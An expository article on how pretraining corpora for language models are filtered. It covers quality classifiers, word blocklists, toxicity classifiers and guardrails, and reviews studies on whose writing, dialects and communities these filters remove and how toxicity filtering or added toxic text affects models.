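There is less evidence on attitudes. TypewriterLM's developers warn that it may produce offensive text and reflects one possible view of the world in 1913, but they did not test its values. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. In the study, 240 people in the United States and Britain predicted how a model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Half predicted Talkie's judgments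 and half predicted those of GPT-5.5, a modern model. Before and after, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people 100 years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among people who used Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Talkie's judgements apparently struck people as less kind than they had expected of the period, which suggests that a model can absorb recognisably dated attitudes from old text. But the experiment measured people's reactions to the model rather than its prejudice. The researchers had also picked questions on which moral opinions might differ between the two eras, and Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size and style as well as in the age of its training text.

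Yakura and colleagues caution against treating such a model as representative of its time, because the written record it learned from is partial and unevenly preserved. Talkie trained on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Farm labourers and domestic servants of the 1920s seldom wrote any of these, though a judge might describe them in a court decision.

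## Quality filters and whose writing they keep

Many people whose grandparents left no written record now post on forums and blogs. Whether a model learns from their posts often depends on a quality classifier, which removes pages because of how they read, not because of who owns them, as a copyright filter does. People with different schooling, jobs and dialects write differently, so the examples of good writing that developers choose for the classifier affect whose writing is kept.

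### How developers build a classifier

To train a quality classifier, developers collect examples of good text and a set of ordinary web pages, usually a random sample from a crawl. Some of the ordinary pages are excellent, so the classifier learns only how the good examples differ from ordinary pages on average.

A training program then fits a scorer that tells the two piles apart. In one of the simplest versions, the score of a page is

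$$s=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_j w_j x_j\Big),$$

where $x_j$ measures how often the word or short phrase $j$ appears on the page, $w_j$ is the weight of that phrase, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Phrases that are typical of the good pile get positive weights, and phrases that are typical of ordinary pages get negative ones. Nothing in the formula checks whether the page is true.

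Finally, developers need a rule for turning scores into decisions. Many keep a fixed share of pages, such as the top 10%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, describes a kind of lottery instead. For each page, a program draws a random number and keeps the page if the number is greater than $1-s$. The draw favours small numbers, so the chance of keeping a page works out at

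$$(2-s)^{-\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. With GPT-3's setting of 9, a page that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance of staying, and a page that scores 0.1 has a 0.3% chance.

The builders of another corpus, the Pile, reused this lottery. According to *The Pile* (2021), they chose a setting of 3 because it left the amount of text they needed. That setting kept 24% of pages, while GPT-3's would have kept 6%.

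### Three standards of good text

GPT-3's quality filter used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to as its examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1% of the sites in a public replica of the Reddit-linked pages supplied 75% of the documents, and that the largest suppliers were mostly British and American news outlets. It also cites research showing that Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas, which the encyclopedia covers less thoroughly. A page about farming could therefore score badly partly because few of the filter's good examples resemble it.

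Developers can also use Wikipedia to judge quality without training a classifier. *CCNet* (2019) describes a small language model, trained on Wikipedia, that scores each page by how predictable its text is. The pages in each language then fall into three equal groups, from most to least predictable.

For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues got better results from a quality classifier trained on instructions and simple explanations than from ones trained on the usual examples of good prose. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on the 10% of pages that each classifier ranked highest. On their scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), the model scored 41.0 with instructions and explanations, 37.5 with a mix like GPT-3's, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone and 34.7 with Reddit-linked pages alone.

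Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used a third standard for its FineWeb-Edu dataset. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a faster scorer on 410,000 of these ratings, checked it against the rest, and kept pages that scored at least 3. They told Llama to award the third point to pages that introduce ideas from school curricula, and the fifth only to pages free of "non-educational or complex content". They chose this level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages.

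The poultry keeper's post about bird flu might earn a point or two for its basic facts about disease, but her table of dates and deaths isn't something schools teach. Many pages fall just short of the threshold. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion.

| Corpus or model | Good examples | Rule for keeping pages | Writing that tends to score well |
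|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit | Lottery weighted towards high scores | Edited articles and books |
| DCLM-Baseline | Instructions with answers, simple explanations | Top 10% of pages | Answers and explanations |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that Llama 3 rated highly for teaching | Score of at least 3 out of 5 | Lessons and textbooks |

Developers still use FineWeb-Edu. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) and *EngGPT2* (2026) both list it among their training data, and Li and colleagues name several later projects that built on their benchmark or methods. Classifiers that favor text resembling Wikipedia, books or pages linked from Reddit are older, and the two largest audits of whose writing passes quality filters mainly tested them.

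### School newspapers and local wealth

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They trained it on 240 million words each of good examples and Common Crawl text, and it sorted new text correctly 92% of the time. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Students at most schools write about similar things, such as sport and school events, which makes places easier to compare.

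The researchers matched average scores for 968 of the schools to census and education data. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in places with more expensive homes, more graduates and fewer rural residents. Each effect was modest when the researchers held the others constant. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree.

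These effects can add up. One school might be in a wholly rural county where 20% of adults have degrees, and another in a wholly urban county where 60% do. If the second school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost four times as much, the researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 12.5 points between the two schools' average scores. Under GPT-3's lottery, an increase of that size, from 0.25 to 0.375, would nearly double a page's chance of staying in the corpus, from 0.65% to 1.27%.

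But all these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so they don't predict any single newspaper's score well. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A keeper who writes a short post about her own flock would lose points for both style and length. The sample left out schools that had no website or used a different website template.

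Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether the scores agreed with other ideas of quality:

- **Accuracy:** articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores.
- **Exam marks:** among 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did. Essays about advertising did especially well.
- **Literary prizes:** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

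The first result matters most for a model's knowledge because accurate news outlets opt out of AI training more often than inaccurate ones, and a classifier like this would not correct that imbalance.

The researchers say the classifier encodes a language ideology, a set of often unspoken beliefs about which kinds of language are better. They argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting one. They cite Trouillot's history of Haiti as an example of how archives, too, can favour colonial voices.

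### What website owners write about themselves

School newspapers are a narrow sample of the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators. They used these pages to identify each site's topic, its location, and the occupations of the individuals behind it. They then ran one other page from each site through ten filters. Five scored quality by similarity to sources such as Wikipedia, one applied a set of simple rules, and four identified English text.

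For most of the scoring filters, one study simulated a strict policy that kept only the top 10% of pages and a mild one that removed only the bottom 10%. A filter that treated every group alike would keep 10% of each group's pages under the strict policy and remove 10% under the mild one. Under the strict policy, a classifier based on GPT-3's sources kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites and 37% from game developers' sites. Under the mild policy, it removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from estate agents' sites. Across occupations, pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower.

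These results fit the classifiers' examples of good text, which include many news articles and few property listings. A model developer might be happy to lose the listings, but a classifier that gives home inspectors' pages low scores may also remove some of what inspectors know about damp, wiring and roofs.

Not every result favoured powerful groups. All the filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, apparently because many organisations' pages are short, repetitive product descriptions. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's economic output and the scores of its pages.

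**Some of the filters in this audit are still in use.** The simple rules on length, repetition and common words came from Gopher, a 2021 language model. Hugging Face applied rules from the same project when it built FineWeb, and DCLM-Baseline also uses some of them. In the audit, the Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Many of the fashion pages listed products and had probably relied on photographs, so the text alone looked like junk.

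FineWeb's builders also use one of the English detectors that Lucy and colleagues tested. All four detectors gave lower scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detectors did not recognise as English. An English corpus could therefore leave out a Taipei shop's web page that describes its goods in English and Chinese.

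Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller. Their sample also excludes sites that have no page about who created them.

### African American Language in what survives

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many Black Americans speak. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public corpora for the variety, using a classifier built from tweets. In most of the corpora, it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. They treated FineWeb-Edu separately because it was built by selecting educational text. The share there was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of the share in their sample of FineWeb.

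They also ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that the tweet-based classifier rated as very likely to be in African American Language, and on pages it rated as very likely to be in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so likeness to Wikipedia does not always count against the dialect.

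This evidence is weaker than the count of 13 suggests, because the classifier often mislabelled web pages. Three native speakers of the dialect, all with training in linguistics, checked a sample of texts from the corpus C4. They found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts that the classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be in it. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a good filter should remove. The comparison used the same 80% cut-off. The pages in the first set were also about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that shorter pages usually score lower.

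A second experiment used more reliable sources: conversation transcripts, hip-hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts their highest scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but such transcripts are scarce online. The experiment also included no matching texts in mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally.

**Much of the dialect that survives may not come from its speakers.** The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by native speakers. They suspected that most of these were not written by humans. Others included companies' social media posts that imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents the classifier found in C4 shared passages with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor record of everyday speech.

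These judgements are uncertain. In an earlier study, annotators doubted 21% of texts that people really had written in the dialect. The three annotators in the C4 study agreed fairly well about which texts native speakers had written, but hardly at all about which ones reinforced stereotypes. Their overall figure of 24.5% for stereotyped texts therefore deserves little weight.

Even so, the results are a good example of archival silence caused by distortion. Training on C4 would expose a model to the dialect, but often through advertising, song lyrics and machine-generated text. Relaxing a filter might not help, because it could let in more of the same imitations.

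Penedo and colleagues provide some evidence that filtering for educational value affects the trained model as well as the corpus. They compared the perplexity of a model trained on FineWeb with that of an otherwise identical model trained on FineWeb-Edu. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Text to predict | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
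|---|---|---|
| Tweets associated with African American speakers | 247 | 575 |
| Tweets associated with white speakers | 99 | 192 |
| Reddit posts | 24 | 30 |
| Scientific papers from a preprint archive | 32 | 23 |

Filtering for educational value made both African American and white tweets harder to predict, so much of the change reflects a general loss of informal writing. But the gap also widened. Perplexity on the African American tweets was 2.5 times as high as on the white ones for the model trained on FineWeb, and 3.0 times as high for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. Perplexity measures prediction rather than understanding, and the researchers did not test whether the FineWeb-Edu model was worse at answering questions in the dialect.

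### The case for filtering

Developers accept such losses because filtering raises models' test scores for the same amount of computing. When Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters, adding their quality classifier to simpler rules raised the average score from 27.5 to 30.2. A larger model trained mostly on their filtered corpus scored 64% on the exam-style test MMLU. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing to train.

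FineWeb-Edu brought similar gains. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46%.

Part of this gain comes from matching the text to the test, since pages suited to school teaching are likely to help with school science. Some developers now do this deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a classifier that finds documents similar to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of tokens. This is sensible if the benchmarks cover what users need, but it makes the choice of benchmarks even more important.

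Very strict filtering can also hurt a model's performance, according to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto's account of *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). For that study, researchers used GPT-3's randomized filtering method at six levels of strictness to produce corpora of equal size. One possible reason for the harm is that the filter's score is only a rough proxy for quality, so developers who select too hard for it end up with pages that score well but aren't necessarily good.

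### When large models do better without filters

All these comparisons limit how much computing a model can use. Mohri and colleagues tested what happens without that limit. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl. They let models train on the same text many times, then compared the best result from each version of the data.

With a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. For the smallest model, it showed no sign of catching up with four of the five. The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, left only about 14 million tokens to learn from, but it still lost when the researchers gave it 100 million.

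They also tested plainly bad text by scrambling the word order of extra web pages and adding twice as many tokens of it as the original sample contained. A model with 330 million parameters still performed better than it did when trained on the original sample alone. The researchers suggest that scrambled text retains some information, because "France" and "Paris" still appear together. A larger model may also have enough capacity to keep the scrambled text from interfering with what it learns from the rest.

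Unfiltered text takes more compute to overtake filtered text as the corpus grows. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before the unfiltered text gave better results, three passes at 2 billion tokens, and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From this, the researchers projected that for all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in Li and colleagues' pool, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about $5\times10^{26}$, one two-thousandth of the projected amount, and cite a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030.

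This projection extends results from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. It compares the unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, which was built without a quality classifier, so it does not predict when the full pool would overtake DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. The experiments left out post-training and machine-generated training text, and small samples contain fewer duplicates than the whole web. For now, developers with limited computing power have good reason to filter.

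If the projection holds, keeping low-scoring pages will eventually not reduce models' performance. That would remove the main argument for excluding writing by home inspectors or rural students, but it would not prove that the resulting models were fairer. Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts, and tested them on three benchmarks. They did not test whether the models handled dialects better, described groups more accurately or favoured different moral judgements. Average performance can improve while predictions for one group's writing get worse, as happened with FineWeb-Edu and tweets.

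Even an unfiltered corpus is only as balanced as what the crawler collected. RedPajama-v2 is among the least filtered of the corpora that Deas and colleagues searched, and it had the highest share of African American Language. That was still only 0.18% of documents, including those the classifier mislabeled.

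## Harm filters and whose lives they remove from the record

Harm filters target particular content, such as insults, threats, slurs and sexual material, whereas quality classifiers lose some people's writing as a side effect of scoring style. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers use word lists, lists of banned sites and toxicity classifiers. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining still relies on simple rules about web addresses or profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful text. Such rules match words that are common in abuse, and people who suffer the abuse often need the same words to describe their own lives.

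### The word list behind C4

C4 excludes any document that contains even one word from a blocklist of "bad words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was first used to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. The list contains slurs and the word "porn", but also "sex", so the filter would remove a poultry keeper's guide to telling the sex of a chick.

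Developers often borrow tools made for other purposes. *OSCAR*, a multilingual web corpus, used a list of about 3.7 million adult sites and pages meant mainly for controlling internet access in schools. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the list also covers several social networks because their users can post adult material.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). On average, the removed documents were more than three times as long as the others. One likely reason is that a long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a court judgment is more likely to be removed than a short advert.

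The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample and found that 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the removals in the sample therefore met the standard of the list's makers, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

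The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. By the share formula, African American English made up only about 0.11% of documents before the list was applied and 0.07% after, so the list was not the main reason for its scarcity in C4. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues later found that a classifier of this kind mislabels many web pages.

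Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text at all. They point out that hateful writing often contains no listed word, while a slur can be friendly when members of the group it targets use it among themselves.

### How toxicity classifiers make a similar mistake

A word list treats a slur in a threat the same way as that slur in a victim's statement to the police. A classifier can consider the rest of the sentence, but it learns from examples that people have rated. Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, learned from online comments. Its score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The score doesn't measure how severe the insult is.

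Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, discuss two ways in which toxicity classifiers go wrong. One is by treating the names of groups as signs of toxicity. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 rated comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 3% of the toxic ones and 0.5% of the rest. The word then appears in 30 toxic comments and 45 harmless ones. A comment containing it is toxic 40% of the time, four times the average, so the classifier can lower its overall error by treating the word as a warning sign. It may then give a high toxicity score to a harmless sentence such as "my gay brother keeps hens".

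Classifiers also give higher average toxicity scores to African American English, and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces this to biased labels in the training examples. If raters mistake a dialect for rudeness, a classifier that reproduces their judgements perfectly will repeat the mistake.

### Which people the filters remove

Outsiders can test a filter only if its developers describe it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and corpora. They found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out:

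- using only trusted sources
- collecting pages that chosen sites link to
- quality classifiers
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and similar rules
- lists of banned sites
- human reviewers
- a company's own safety policy

The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, described no strategy for removing harmful content. Developers had also become less open over time, often giving the subject only a sentence or two. The Dolma corpus's developers were an exception, and even checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects.

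Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven published filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names and look up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter would remove.

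| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
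| Quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

One of the two groups of women lost the largest share under all five harm filters, although the difference is negligible for Perspective. The effect on the corpus would be small, since women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list. The quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages would raise their share to 24.7%. Most of the imbalance between men and women was therefore already in the crawl.

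Some of the matches were plainly mistakes. The version of Hatebase in this test often matched "married to" and "of white". The C4 list most often matched "dick", which probably included many men of that name. Other removals had more to do with sexual content. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five before filtering. A developer may welcome the removal of such pages, but they may include interviews and obituaries as well as pornography.

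The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A quality classifier cannot replace a harm filter either. The quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences, but 69% of those that at least one harm filter had flagged.

The experiment counts only people with a Wikidata entry, so it cannot show how filtering affects people who never became well known. It also mostly removed single sentences, while C4's builders discarded whole documents, so their list would have removed more mentions than the table suggests.

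### Four filters and three guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares corpus filters with guardrails, which are models that screen requests to a chatbot and its replies. A guardrail leaves the corpus intact but can stop a chatbot from discussing a subject it has learned about.

The researchers tested the C4 word list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from an academic safety benchmark. From about 103,000 Common Crawl documents, they collected 72,659 sentences that they describe as flagged by at least one filter. They then measured how often each system flagged sentences in this set that mentioned particular groups. In the table below, cisgender people are those who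 are not transgender.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
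| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. The table supports this for the three guardrails and the C4 word list. But the other three filters flagged men and women at almost the same rate, and Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people.

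These percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, not of the whole corpus, so a group can have a high percentage without losing more text overall. Suppose the C4 list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about women and 20 of every 1,000 about men. If the other filters flag 12 more sentences about women and 22 more about men, the list accounts for 20 of 32 flagged sentences about women (62.5%) and 20 of 42 about men (47.6%). That gap is close to the one in the table, even though the list removes the same share of both groups' sentences. The earlier experiment suggests that the list does remove more mentions of women, but at rates of 3–4%, not 61%.

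The figures also don't fit the team's description of the set. If each sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' flagging rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For men, they add up to 77%. Some sentences may have entered the set in another way, or the cut-offs may have differed between the two steps.

The results for Central Americans are even harder to interpret. A list of mostly sexual words matched 99.3% of the sentences, while a list of slurs matched 0.2%, which suggests that nearly all the sentences came from one kind of page. Sexual adverts that list women by nationality would produce this pattern, especially if many sites carried the same text. In that case the filters would be removing adverts, and the more serious problem would be how little else the sample contained about Central Americans. Someone would have to remove the duplicates and read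 the sentences to find out.

The guardrails tended to agree with the C4 word list. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each scored about 0.50, and Llama Guard scored 0.25. The guardrails could be reacting to sexual words regardless of context, or they could simply be detecting sexual content, as intended.

### Reasons to keep and reasons to remove

To compare the systems with human judgement, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged.

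These numbers probably overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are harder than average. The students saw each sentence without the page around it and were instructed to weigh the harm of removing it as well as the harm of keeping it. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Two students also cannot represent the groups concerned.

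Their reasons are more informative than the percentages. Stranisci and colleagues sorted them into pairs, with the number of sentences for each.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Reason to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities (41) | Makes sex workers visible (22) |
| Race | Treats people as sexual or racial objects (32) | Represents a group (37) |
| Politics | Slanted framing (17) | Expresses a political viewpoint (54) |
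| Risk | Invites risky behaviour (35) | Gives practical information (76) |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination (14) | First-person testimony (16) |

Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it. A student wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts might need the information. The sentences about sex work were harder to judge. The students marked an advert for webcam performers for removal because it objectified them, but wanted to keep an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The two adverts are similar, and a stricter definition of toxicity would not settle which reason should take priority.

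An archivist can keep an offensive record and restrict access to it, whereas a corpus filter usually only keeps or deletes.

### What toxicity filtering does to a model

Removing toxic text makes a model less toxic. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered corpora. For one set of models, they started with C4 without its word-list filter and removed documents whose Perspective toxicity scores were above various cut-offs. They also tried the word-list filter and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. The table compares each of these models with one trained on all the text.

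| Documents removed | Text left | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the C4 list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. This matters if the model will be used to moderate a forum. The word list removed nearly as much text as the 0.5 cut-off and harmed recognition as much, but reduced toxic output less.

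Answers to ordinary questions also got slightly worse, by 2.0% at the 0.5 cut-off and 2.7% at 0.3. Having less text to train on might explain some of this decline, but not necessarily all of it, because a quality filter that removed 27% of C4 improved the answers by 1.2%. The researchers trained only one model for most filters, so small differences could be noise.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar reduction in toxicity with models of about the same size. They gave each model harmless openings and had it continue each one 25 times. A model trained on C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the openings, compared with 17% for a model trained on the 22% of documents that remained after filtering. The researchers used Perspective both to filter the documents and to score the continuations, so a model could have learned only to get low toxicity scores from Perspective. But human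 raters also found the text from the detoxified models less toxic.

The improvement came with worse performance for the groups that toxicity filters are meant to protect. Welbl and colleagues report that detoxified models became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found that such models also wrote worse continuations of African American English. Both studies included methods that act after pretraining, so filtering the corpus does not account for all of the damage. A detoxified model might insult a group less often partly because it has become worse at writing about that group.

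### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most people use a model only after post-training, which can suppress behaviour that the base model learned. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the builders of DataComp-LM) tested whether including some toxic text in pretraining makes such behaviour easier to suppress.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. Models learn more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

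$$\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

which is 0 when the direction is separate from all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with the one for, say, informal speech. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then damage its informal speech too.

The researchers first trained a tiny model to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. When they gave it more examples of a rare pattern, that pattern's entanglement fell towards the average. They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as 0% to 25% of the total. With 25%, simple classifiers that read the model's internal numbers detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average.

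The table shows how toxic the models' output was on the ToxiGen test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
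| Training on better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but made every treatment for toxicity work better. Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan text gave less toxic output than strong steering of the model trained without it, and did less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

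There are several reasons not to apply the 10% figure to commercial systems. The models were small, and the gain from training on example conversations, a standard part of post-training, was under two points. Strong steering noticeably worsened the prediction of ordinary text. The researchers added 4chan posts to C4 instead of replacing part of it, so some of the benefit could come from more text, or more informal text. The output was scored by Perspective, which has the biases already described. In a separate test of 200 attacks meant to force harmful replies, 38.5% succeeded against the steered model trained with 4chan text and 46% against the steered model trained without it, a difference of 15 attacks that could be due to chance.

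The result may also apply only to toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand abusive behaviour to avoid it, whereas filtering seems to give more lasting protection against specialist knowledge, such as biology with possible military uses.

### What developers should still remove

The argument for keeping some abuse covers insults that a model can learn to recognise, but not a leaked medical record or a post that gives a harassment victim's home address. A model that repeats such details can harm the person again, and it learns little of general use from them. The person never chose to enter the record, so leaving the details out respects what Carter calls a natural silence.

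Toxicity filters are poorly suited to protecting privacy. Stranisci and colleagues ran guardrails, including Llama Guard, on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and about a third of Llama Guard's warnings concerned privacy. Developers can instead search for personal details and replace them with markers, leaving the rest of the page intact, as the Apertus team did with e-mail addresses.

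Sexual images of children, a concern for developers who train models on pictures as well as text, are the clearest case for removal. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, every copy violates the child again, and no argument about balance or representation justifies keeping them. Developers can find exact matches using digital fingerprints of known images, which child-protection organisations maintain. A word list aimed at the same crime would also remove survivors' memoirs, court reports and advice for parents.

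One alternative to deleting biased or abusive text is to add other text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) worked with a small model trained on about 100 million words. For each sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender switched. The model showed clearly less bias on stereotype tests, while duplicating the same number of random sentences had only a small effect.

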